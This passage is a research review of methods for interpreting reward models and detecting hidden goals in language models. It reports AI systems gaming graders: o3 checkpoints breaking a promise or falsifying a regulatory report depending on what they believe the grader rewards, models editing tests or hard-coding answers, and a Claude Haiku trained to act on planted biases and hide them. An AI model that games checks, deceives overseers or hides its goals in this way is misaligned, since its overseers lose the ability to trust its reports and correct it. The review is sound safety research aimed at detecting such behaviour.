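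A reward model may encode verbosity without using it, but the known readout makes this easier to check. If w is the readout's weight vector and c is the direction that the verbosity probe reads, w · c is the change in score for each step along c. If w · c is near zero, the readout barely uses this direction, however accurate the probe is.

Huo and colleagues measured how far an answer's final state lay from the centres of clusters of labelled examples. They treated a short distance to the harmlessness clusters, for example, as a sign that the score relied on harmlessness, but distance only measures resemblance to those examples. It was still useful for spotting unreliable scores. During training, they dropped answers that were far from every cluster, and the policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they dropped the same number of answers at random.

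### Scores built from features

Layers are awkward units for an explanation, because "the last MLP added 5.6 points" doesn't tell anyone what the model liked about the answer. A sparse autoencoder rewrites h as a sum of features, each with a strength fᵢ and a direction dᵢ. The score then becomes

r ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ) + constant

and w · dᵢ is the number of points that feature i adds per unit of strength. The formula is approximate because the autoencoder doesn't rebuild h perfectly.

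Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a sparse autoencoder into the reward model, so that the score is exactly the sum of each feature's strength times its weight. They trained the autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama, removed all the later layers and froze the part of the autoencoder that turns activations into features. They then trained the earlier layers and the feature weights on preference pairs. In the version built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active for any answer.

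This didn't make the reward model less accurate. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork, which has nearly twice as many parameters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the score was 68.4.

The sum is exact, but GPT-4o guessed the features' names from passages that activated them. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "ethical considerations", yet one of its listed passages is a stock closing line that invites further questions. Another, labelled as covering calculations and programming, is active on boxed final answers, which Nagilla and colleagues found far more often in high-reward solutions. If these features actually detect the closing line and the box, their positive weights are biases that the labels obscure.

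To show that the features give control over the score, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores rose for safe answers to safety prompts and hardly changed for everything else. Much of this result was guaranteed, because changing a weight doesn't affect how strongly any feature activates, so only answers that activate the feature can change score. The experiment did establish that this feature is active mainly on safe answers.

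*BiasReducer* (2026) addresses the naming problem by rewriting answers. A sparse decomposition doesn't identify which coordinate represents length, but lengthening an answer and then shortening it should move the length coordinate in opposite directions. A label that passes this kind of test is much more trustworthy than one GPT-4o inferred from a handful of passages.

When there is no reward model to inspect, *IR³* (2026) infers a reward function by inverse reinforcement learning, then splits it into features in the same way. The features explain the inferred function, so any ambiguity in the inference also affects them.

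### Safety features and the training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to trace a reward model's behaviour back to its training pairs. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs, mostly about safety, and fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features three-quarters of the way up the network. Each feature then got a contrast score:

s = (F⁺ − F⁻) / (F⁺ + F⁻ + C)

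F⁺ is the feature's total activation over the preferred answers, and F⁻ is its total over the rejected ones. C is the average of F⁺ + F⁻ across all features, and it keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If the totals are 30 and 10 and C is 20, s is 20/60, or about 0.33. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest contrasts for relevance to safety and gave 32 of them the top rating.

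The top-ranked feature, with a contrast of 0.59, shows how unreliable such labels can be. GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. But its positive contrast means it was more active in the preferred answers, which in this data were usually the safer ones. The feature may respond to any mention of a harmful topic, including in a refusal.

Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to find the training pairs that taught safety most strongly. They swapped the labels on those pairs, so that the worse answer was marked as preferred, and retrained the reward model. The table gives RewardBench scores for the smaller model after they swapped 5% of the labels.

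| Pairs with swapped labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random pairs | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Pairs chosen by the gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Pairs chosen by safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Swapping just 0.5% of the pairs, about 500, selected using the features lowered the safety score to 83.1. So the features find the pairs that matter for safety and not those that matter for ordinary conversation. This doesn't show whether the reward model uses those features when it scores an answer, because Shi and colleagues changed only the data, not the features. A search for the wording of refusals might have picked many of the same pairs, so it would make a good baseline.

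They also tried to improve safety by deleting the pairs that ranked lowest on the safety features. Deleting 4% of the pairs this way raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2. Random deletions of 2% to 10% produced scores between 91.2 and 93.0, so the 1.9-point gain is not much larger than the noise.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Most of these methods require a hypothesis to test. Reward models make hypotheses easy to find because they will score any text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their own vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma. All the answers share a prompt, so the arbitrary offset between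 prompts can't affect the ranking.

Two small reward models from the same developer gave different results. The one built on Gemma ranked variants of "love" and "wonder" near the top, along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The lowest-scoring items were slurs and words for violence in the Gemma model, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama model. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups.

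A low score for the name of a group could mean that it's a strange answer to the question. To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used a website where volunteers had ranked about 7,500 Wikipedia topics. "Black people" ranked around 203rd among the volunteers, while its average rank across the reward models was 6,591. The volunteers weren't a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

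Christian and colleagues also searched for the lowest-scoring short strings. The word "Jews" appeared among them (next to code fragments) both when the question was about the greatest thing ever and when it was about the worst. If the model represented the group as bad, the word should have scored well as an answer to the question about the worst thing. Low scores on both questions suggest that the model penalises any mention of the group. The researchers suspect that such words appear too often in the rejected answers of the training data, though they didn't test this.

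The search for high-scoring strings turned up another bias, toward bold type. The Gemma model scored "LOVE" 4.6 as the greatest thing ever, but 9.0 with the asterisks that mark bold type. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this difference means people should prefer the bold version 99% of the time.

More common words also tended to score higher. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in two, five or eight of the ten models, depending on the question. Preference data offers no obvious explanation, but training a network to predict text would be expected to make it favour common words, so the researchers suspected that the effect carried over from the base model.

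### Values from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up that suspicion in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). Across ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the top ten tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models, so even the Llama models favoured communion in their top ten.

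The same split appeared in the language models underneath, both before and after instruction training. To compare them directly, Christian and colleagues asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. Up to a scale and a constant, the reward for a word y is

log P(y under Llama) − log P(y under Gemma)

They weighted this difference by the word's average probability in the two models, to keep words that neither model would use from dominating the list. Out of more than 85,000 shared tokens, "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second to last, just above a marker for bold type.

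Reward models from the wild differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues trained their own, with identical data and settings for Llama and Gemma. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed early on, and then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through 77,000 pairs. With another data set, about 100,000 pairs mostly removed it. However, reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs, and a pair of outside models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000. (The training method for those two deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, which could preserve its values as well.)

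The controlled runs are strong evidence that the base model causes the difference. It is less clear how much this difference affects ordinary scoring. Preference pairs mostly contain long answers, so training provides little information about how to score isolated words, and the base model's influence is likely to last longest there.

### From a scan to an internal check

A scan like this provides the two answers to one prompt, the difference in score, and the prediction about which answer should score higher that an internal check needs. One-word answers also make patching cleaner. "Freedom" and "love" can each be a single token, so the two texts match at every other position, and a patch doesn't mix two different sentences the way it did in Nadaf's experiment.

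Reward training could have created the internal difference between the two words that leads the Llama models to score "freedom" higher, or the difference could already exist in the base model and the new readout could pick it up. To check, a researcher can apply the trained readout w to the base model's final states for both words. If "freedom" already scores higher by a similar margin, the readout has picked up a difference that was there before reward training. Christian and colleagues call for mechanistic work on how values pass from the base model to the reward model, but they don't propose this test.

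The effect of bold type suggests that reward models have features for formatting. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in six reward models built on Llama. They generated 500 answers, each in a formatted version and a plain-text version with the same words, and looked for features that were consistently more active on the formatted one. Then they set the ten best candidates to zero. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where good formatting can favour the wrong answer, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average, with little or no loss in overall performance. Unlike the experiments with safety features, this one changed the features inside a finished reward model, so it is direct evidence that they affect the score.

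Most of the formatting features were in layers 1 to 3, but Sun and colleagues only searched layers 0 to 9. Their autoencoders came from the base model and rebuilt the reward model's activations badly in later layers, so there may be formatting features there that they missed. Rebuilding the activations also changed the scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points, even with no features removed. The fair comparison is therefore with a network that runs on rebuilt activations and keeps the ten features.

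*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) works with single neurons instead. It picks the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with a surface property such as length, then estimates what the scores would be if those neurons had the same activations for both answers. Longer answers are often better, so some of the chosen neurons may also represent quality. Choosing neurons by comparing rewritten versions of the same answer would reduce that risk.

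### An order of work for one reward model

The cheap steps come first, since they decide what the expensive ones should test.

1. Write the claim as a prediction about pairs of answers to the same prompt. "The score measures medical accuracy" becomes: the more accurate answer scores higher, and padding an answer without adding facts leaves its score where it was.

2. Scan the outputs for surprises. Score one-word answers to a question and its opposite, search for strings with extreme scores, and check whether the base model shares any odd preference that turns up.

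3. Confirm each surprise on a few hundred new rewrites. With 200 pairs, a change that raises the score 60% of the time is nearly three standard errors away from a coin toss. The built-in bias tests in Nadaf's library use one to three pairs each, which is enough for a demonstration but not for a verdict.

4. Split the score differences by layer, and probe for the suspected property with the usual controls for probes. This takes seconds per pair and produces a shortlist of components.

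5. Patch the shortlisted components, and some from the early and middle layers that contributed little. At half an hour per pair for a full sweep, one processor can cover 48 pairs in a day. Remove likely backups together, and be suspicious of any patch that moves the score by more than the gap between the two answers.

6. Look for features that respond to the property, and test their names by rewriting answers. Then set them to zero. The bias should shrink while accuracy on unrelated pairs stays the same, and zeroing random features of similar strength shouldn't do the same job.

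7. If the training data seem to be the cause, remove or correct the pairs that activate those features most, train again several times with different random seeds, and repeat the scan. The search for extreme strings is worth running once more at this point, because a policy trained on the new scores will be running a similar search of its own.

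## Trying the methods on systems whose goals are known

Those steps give a researcher a list of a reward model's biases, but not the number of biases they missed. To find that out, the researcher has to try the steps on a model whose biases are already known. False alarms matter as much as misses. Suppose an audit reports hidden goals in 30 of 100 models. If the audit never makes mistakes, 30 models have hidden goals, but if it raises a false alarm on 30% of harmless models, possibly none do. The report would be the same in both cases, so researchers have to test the audit on models with known goals and on models without hidden goals.

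Neuroscientists can rarely test their methods on a system whose goals are known. An experimenter decides how much juice a monkey gets but not how much the monkey values it, so there is no correct value to compare with the inferred one. Researchers can instead use simulated neurons, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did to expose false positives, or a machine that people already understand.

### A microprocessor and two simulated networks

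In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran three video games. They removed its transistors one at a time and found some whose removal stopped only one game from running. In a brain, such a result might suggest a region for playing Donkey Kong, but these transistors perform basic operations that aren't specific to any game. The activity of other transistors tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. The methods found real patterns in the data but didn't explain how the chip processes information. Brains may suit these methods better than chips do, since a chip has much less redundancy, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that the methods work.

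In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) had more success with a network they built themselves. Its eight simulated neurons received an input of −1 or 1. The reward was 1 when exactly two neurons fired in response to −1 or exactly six fired in response to 1, and 0 otherwise. Chalk and colleagues optimised each neuron for this reward, with a penalty for depending too closely on the input and the other neurons. They then treated the firing as behaviour and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward from it.

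For a network without any input, the answer is a formula. Up to scale and a constant,

reward of a state = Σᵢ log [P(neuron i's state, given the others) / P(neuron i's state)]

Suppose two neurons each fire half the time and match each other 90% of the time. Each neuron adds log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, to a state's score when they match, and log(0.1/0.5), or about −1.61, when they differ. Matching states therefore score about 4.4 higher than the others, and we would infer that the network's function is to keep the two neurons matched.

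When there was an input, the researchers had to search for the reward function that best explained the firing. The inferred rewards fell into two groups, and the higher group contained exactly the states the researchers had rewarded. They could also use the inferred function to predict how the remaining neurons would adapt after one was lost.

This test was easy in one respect, because the network was built to be optimal for the kind of objective that the inference assumes. Chalk and colleagues warn that results could be misleading for a circuit that is only roughly optimal. They also note that real recordings come with no true reward for comparison, so researchers would have to check the inferred reward by predicting activity under new conditions. That check mattered in their simulation of a larger network, where they had to assume a general form for the reward. All three forms they tried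 recovered the true reward reasonably well, but the form in which only the number of active neurons mattered failed to predict the network's activity when they raised the penalty.

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) used a known answer to check what a successful readout means. The researchers trained networks of 50 units to predict reward in tasks that mice had performed, in which a drink followed a smell by 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In one task, the drink didn't arrive on 10% of trials, so a long wait could mean that the trial was already over. Because the researchers had written the task, they could calculate at every moment the ideal probability of being at each of 25 points in a trial.

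Nobody trained the networks to compute these probabilities, but a linear readout of their activity explained 76% of the variance in the probabilities, compared with 50% for untrained networks. Value estimates from some untrained networks with well-chosen random weights were nearly as good as those from trained networks.

The networks differed more in how their activity changed over time. When no drink follows the smell, the ideal probabilities return to their resting state after 15 steps, or three seconds. Trained networks took 49 steps on average, and the best untrained network took about 200. So even the trained networks didn't follow the ideal calculation closely, which the readout alone wouldn't have shown.

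### Recovering feedback that researchers chose

AI researchers can choose what a model is trained on and then check whether a method recovers it. In an early attempt, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues trained three small language models to write cheerful film reviews. The reward came from a published list of words that people had rated from −4 to 4 ("great" is rated 3.1 and "dreadful" −1.9). A text's reward was the sum of its words' ratings divided by five, within fixed limits.

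The researchers measured how far the activations moved when they replaced a neutral word with a positive or negative one, as in changing "That movie was okay" to "That movie was great". They trained a probe to predict this distance, with a minus sign for negative words, without using the ratings in training. They then compared its predictions with the ratings.

The probes usually got the sign of a word's rating right, for 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. But they hardly recovered the order of the ratings. The best probe had a Kendall correlation of 0.09, so it ranked about 55% of word pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two probes ranked words no better than chance.

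Marks and colleagues suggest that a linear probe may be too simple to recover such fine distinctions, or that the models may never have learned them. In one model, the probe was more accurate for words that the model wrote more often, which supports the second explanation. The researchers knew what they had rewarded but not what the models had learned, so anyone who trains a model to have a goal needs separate evidence that it learned that goal.

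In a second experiment, the models learned either from people's preferences for helpful answers or from a data set that favoured toxic ones. Probes separated text deserving positive feedback from text deserving negative feedback with at least 99.8% accuracy. However, polite and toxic texts use different words, so this figure means little without a text-only baseline.

A 2026 experiment with a small Qwen model made this kind of comparison. The model learned arithmetic from a program that checked its answers, but the program also accepted one wrong answer, the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this loophole until the experimenter printed the wrong answer in the prompt and included an example of copying it. About five training steps later, it was copying the wrong answer every time.

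A linear probe distinguished copied answers from honest ones, ranking 99.8% of pairs correctly. But comparing the model's answer with the one in the prompt was right every time, and using only the answer's size ranked 98% of pairs correctly. Before the model began writing, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe performed close to chance. The experimenter also tried to produce a better-hidden trick by accepting only answers with written working, but the model got better at arithmetic instead of learning to fake the working.

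These were single training runs on a tiny model, so larger models may well learn tricks that their outputs don't reveal. The experiment does show that even a probe with near-perfect accuracy on a known flaw is useful only if it does better than someone reading the outputs.

### Opposite beliefs about the grader

When a model with the wrong goal behaves just like a model with the right one, their outputs don't show which is which. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied a case of this. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores its work. A reward-seeking model behaves as well as any other as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Its behaviour differs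 only if it believes that the grader rewards something the developers don't want.

The researchers therefore changed what the model believed by training it on about 4,600 invented documents for each belief, including style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. The documents described what some authority preferred and never how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't simply imitate behaviour described in them. Describing the grader in the prompt wouldn't have worked well, because the model might have disbelieved the description or recognised a test.

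Most of the beliefs were about harmless points of programming style. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or with a compact expression called a comprehension. If a model starts using comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have assumed that users like them too. In early tests, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar assumption. It started writing comprehensions after learning that EU law favoured them, because it concluded that the leadership must endorse the law.

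To rule this out, the researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. In one copy, the grader G prefers a feature f and another authority D prefers the alternative. In the other copy, the preferences are swapped. Then

grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f (G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, however much it likes comprehensions, and a model that sides with D has a negative gap. (When averaging over tasks, the researchers used log-odds, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

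They applied this to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a run that taught capabilities and included no safety training. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap measured against each of the three grew during training. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, which is evidence against later checkpoints simply absorbing documents better. The growth was clear on some evaluations but small or uncertain on others.

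The researchers then replaced programming style with honesty. In one evaluation, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
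| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was honest mostly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

### Checking the grader gap on known cases

These results would be weak evidence if the method pointed to the grader in every model, so Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the authority each version was trained to please. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader instead.

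The researchers attribute this result to the model, not the measurement. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, the training to please users had worked least well on this model, and the gaps did move towards users compared with the original. These points are reasonable, but they depend on knowing how the model was trained. An auditor without that knowledge would have concluded that the model preferred the grader to users. Changes in the gap are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute size.

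The more demanding test used two models that the researchers hadn't trained. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had rewarded gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 for passing programming tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. After this training, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become the more strongly reward-seeking of the two.

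We know only that these two models cheat. A model could learn to edit test files as a habit, without any general goal of doing what graders want, so a larger gap wasn't guaranteed. But the invented documents never mentioned test files, and it is hard to see why a narrow habit would make a model follow a grader's Python style preferences.

The grader gap measures behaviour, so it can be used to check methods that examine a model's internals. Suppose someone trains a probe to read which style the grader prefers. The probe should give opposite answers in the two copies of a model, but it would do so even if the model represented the grader's preference without using it. A better test is to remove the probe's direction from both copies. If the model uses that information to choose, the grader gap should shrink. In the model trained to please the leadership, the same removal should not change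 the gap between leadership and users, because that gap doesn't depend on the grader.

Researchers could also check whether an internal measure ranks models in the same order as the gap does. The four o3 checkpoints wouldn't be enough by themselves. A meaningless measure has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking four models correctly, and anything that grows during training, such as the length of the model's reasoning, would easily rank the checkpoints correctly. The measure should also rise more in Redwood's gpt-oss-120b than in its Kimi K2.5.

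Some candidates for such a measure exist. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Measuring the grader gap with and without that steering would connect the two lines of work. Researchers would first have to check the probe or steering direction in each copy, since training on the documents also changes the network.

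### Explanations in words

All the internal methods so far require a researcher to decide what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that doesn't. One copy of a language model takes a single activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another copy reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes both copies better at reducing the error

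‖h − rebuilt h‖²

The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The training does not reward explanations for being true, so testing the method where the truth is known is especially important.

Anthropic used these explanations when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, references to Russian appeared in the explanations well before the model wrote any Russian, and before the user mentioned vodka. This led the auditors to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

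In another case, the auditors told Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool for running code, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces which features affect an output supported this. References to deception appeared only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the auditors concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

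The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. A user asked for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers took the explanation at one token of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and turned both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two activations at that token made odd answers much more common, while adding a random vector had less effect. The result is fragile, because the model's answers depended on small details of the prompt and the basic behaviour didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

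Explanations often contain false statements about the text the model was processing, such as quotations that aren't in it. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred over several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Researchers can check these statements against the text, but they can't check statements about the model's internal reasoning in the same way.

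Researchers can partly check the explanations against conversations in which the model says it might be in a test. In a scenario that gives Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the explanations mentioned a possible test in fewer conversations than the model did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, which probably explains many of the misses. But even explanations for tokens right next to the model's remark didn't mention a test.

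### An audit with a known answer

For a fuller test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to hide this. An AI agent had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviour.

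Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the new method found the cause in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. So unlike the arithmetic probe, this method revealed something that questioning the model rarely did. It didn't significantly increase how many odd behaviours agents found, but it helped them see what the behaviours had in common. When agents could search the pretraining data alone, they often found the invented study almost at once, and the new method added nothing.

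A 15% success rate is less useful in a real audit than in the benchmark. Ten independent attempts would have an 80% chance of finding the cause at least once, but most of the ten reports would be wrong. The benchmark's grader can pick out the successful report because it has the right answer, which nobody would have in a real audit. We would also need to know how often the same agents report a hidden motive in an ordinary Haiku 3.5.

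The test was probably easier than a real audit because the researchers read activations from a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose. When the researchers used a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

The part that writes the explanations also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned about the Oxford study and might have mentioned it without finding it in the activations. One way to check would be to give it activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If it still mentioned biased reward models, the explanations would be evidence of what the weights contain, which is useful to an auditor, but not of what the misaligned model's activations represented at that moment.

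### From planted goals to unplanned ones

Companies already rely on evidence of this general kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models it covers are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and is unknown to the company. One of its four arguments draws on Anthropic's experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and by itself supports only the weaker conclusion "somewhat unlikely". The other three draw on experience with earlier models, the way the current models were trained, and the company's alignment assessment.

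METR, which evaluates AI models, was less convinced. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. It also covered the whole case, including monitoring and safeguards, so their criticism applies to the methods taken together rather than to any one internal method.

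Success on planted goals might not carry over to goals that arise naturally. Højmark and colleagues doubt that their three test models closely resemble natural reward-seekers, because a small amount of training on examples probably instils surface patterns rather than deep preferences. The problem with the misaligned Haiku is that its training documents supplied a ready-made concept, biased reward models, that an explanation could include. A goal that emerged gradually from millions of scored answers might not correspond to any phrase.

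Redwood's models are closer to the natural case, since nobody showed them how to cheat. They discovered how because the tests rewarded cheating. The Russian answers were entirely accidental, and the training data later confirmed the explanation for them. But answering in the wrong language is a much simpler fault than pursuing a hidden goal.

Researchers could measure how well a detection method carries over between models that were given the same goal in different ways. They might train some models on examples of the goal, some on documents about it, and some by reinforcement learning with a grader whose flaw rewards it. They would develop the method on the first two groups and test it once on the third. If it failed there, its success on the first two would be weak evidence that it could detect goals nobody planted. If it succeeded, the main remaining difference from ordinary training would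 be that the researchers had chosen the grader's flaw rather than failed to notice it.

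## Where brains and AI systems differ

AI researchers can plant a goal in a model to test whether a method finds it, which neuroscientists can't do with a monkey. AI researchers also have several other advantages, mostly in measuring and changing signals. Their disadvantages mostly concern what to look for, where to look, and whose values a signal represents.

| Difference | Effect on the AI check | Step it affects |
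|---|---|---|
| Researchers can record every activation | Easier | Finding the signal |
| They can restart a run from any point | Easier | Assigning values to states |
| They can change any part precisely | Easier | Intervening on the signal |
| They often know the training reward | Easier, but less than it seems | Stating the claim |
| Deployed models usually receive no reward | Harder | Predicting which signals should exist |
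| Language models have no known counterpart of dopamine neurons | Harder | Choosing where to look |
| The scorer and the actor are separate networks | Easier for the scorer, harder for the actor | Drawing conclusions about the policy |
| One model can play many characters | Harder | Saying whose values are in question |
| A model may recognise a test | Harder | Fitting values to choices |

### Recording, repeating and changing

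Kuwabara and colleagues recorded 717 cells in one region of the mouse brain, so they would have missed any signal carried only by other cells. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, a researcher can save the whole running state after each of 32 layers, a total of 131,072 numbers per token. Failing to find a value is therefore stronger evidence that it is absent in a network than in a brain, although the network may still represent it in a form that the probe can't read.

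Some values are easier to measure in AI systems because researchers can restart a run. Xu and colleagues could estimate the value of a partial solution by having the model finish it repeatedly. If 50 of 100 attempts succeed, the estimate is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.05. A neuroscientist can't return a rat to the same moment a hundred times with the same memories, so they have to calculate the rat's values from a learning model with an estimated learning rate.

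Researchers can run one network a thousand times, but the results are still data from one subject. Shin and colleagues studied 27 rats, while Gilg and colleagues tried steering two models and succeeded with only one. Retraining the same network from a different random start might also put the signal somewhere else, and few of the experiments on language models check for this.

Researchers can intervene more precisely in a network than in a brain. The electrical current in Ballesta and colleagues' experiments excited the cells for both juices at once, while an edit to a network changes only the numbers the researcher picks. But even a precise edit can push the network into an unnatural state.

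### Turner's argument about reward

Developers often know exactly what they rewarded, because they wrote the program that computes it, whereas nobody wrote down a mouse's rewards.

It is tempting to assume that a model trained on a known reward has that reward as its goal. Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this doesn't follow. He later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods, a family that includes common ways of training language models by reinforcement learning. The basic update is

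change in weights = α × (reward − expected reward) × ∇ log P(action)

where the last term is the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward determines how far the weights move and whether the action becomes more or less likely. It is not an input to the network, so the network can learn to earn reward without ever representing it.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot does this, its network is processing the trash, the can and the movements of its arm, so the button press strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would only make it more likely to press again, and nothing in its training has made it want that. If it cares about clearing up trash, it has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it could train the robot to stop clearing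 up trash.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes but people don't devote their lives to that. Selection for reward is also equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only way to earn reward is to reach a red object, training can't favor an agent that wants reward over one that wants to reach red things.

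Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but only if the agent explores enough. Turner points out that a real robot would soon destroy itself if it tried every action. He expects trained agents to care about reward somewhat, though not primarily.

### Replies from other researchers

In a reply to the essay, Paul Christiano expects that a system that understands the world well will usually get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favour choosing that way. He argues that a lack of exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly, which is an "extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden, also replying, argues similarly that a model trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out what the human will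 rate highly. In the robot's case, a person who presses the button when the room looks tidy also rewards the robot for pushing trash under the sofa.

Steve Byrnes replies that training may not select the policy with slightly higher reward, because other features of training, such as regularisation, can favour one that earns a little less. He would also soften Turner's claim that agents "won't" maximise reward to say that they "won't necessarily" do so. I think this is the most defensible version of the claim.

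Christiano also argues that human brains do much more than reinforcement learning, so the fact that people don't simply maximise reward is weak evidence about systems trained with it. The same caution applies to any argument that draws conclusions about a network's reward system from the brain's.

Part of the disagreement depends on the learning algorithm. Turner imagines an agent that likes raspberries and avoids a far more rewarding blueberry because it foresees that eating the blueberry would change what it likes. Jacob Cannell answers that an agent that can foresee this change could also foresee the reward, and he bets that existing systems that plan with a learned model would choose the blueberry. His objection is strong for agents that plan this way, but weaker for a policy that training adjusts directly.

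### The evidence since 2022

By 2025, language models often cheated on programming tasks, for example by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner argues that this doesn't refute his claim that reward is not the optimization target. That claim was about agents that pursue the reward signal itself, for instance by overwriting it, whereas a model that fakes a solution is still producing a solution of sorts. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function, which the model did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

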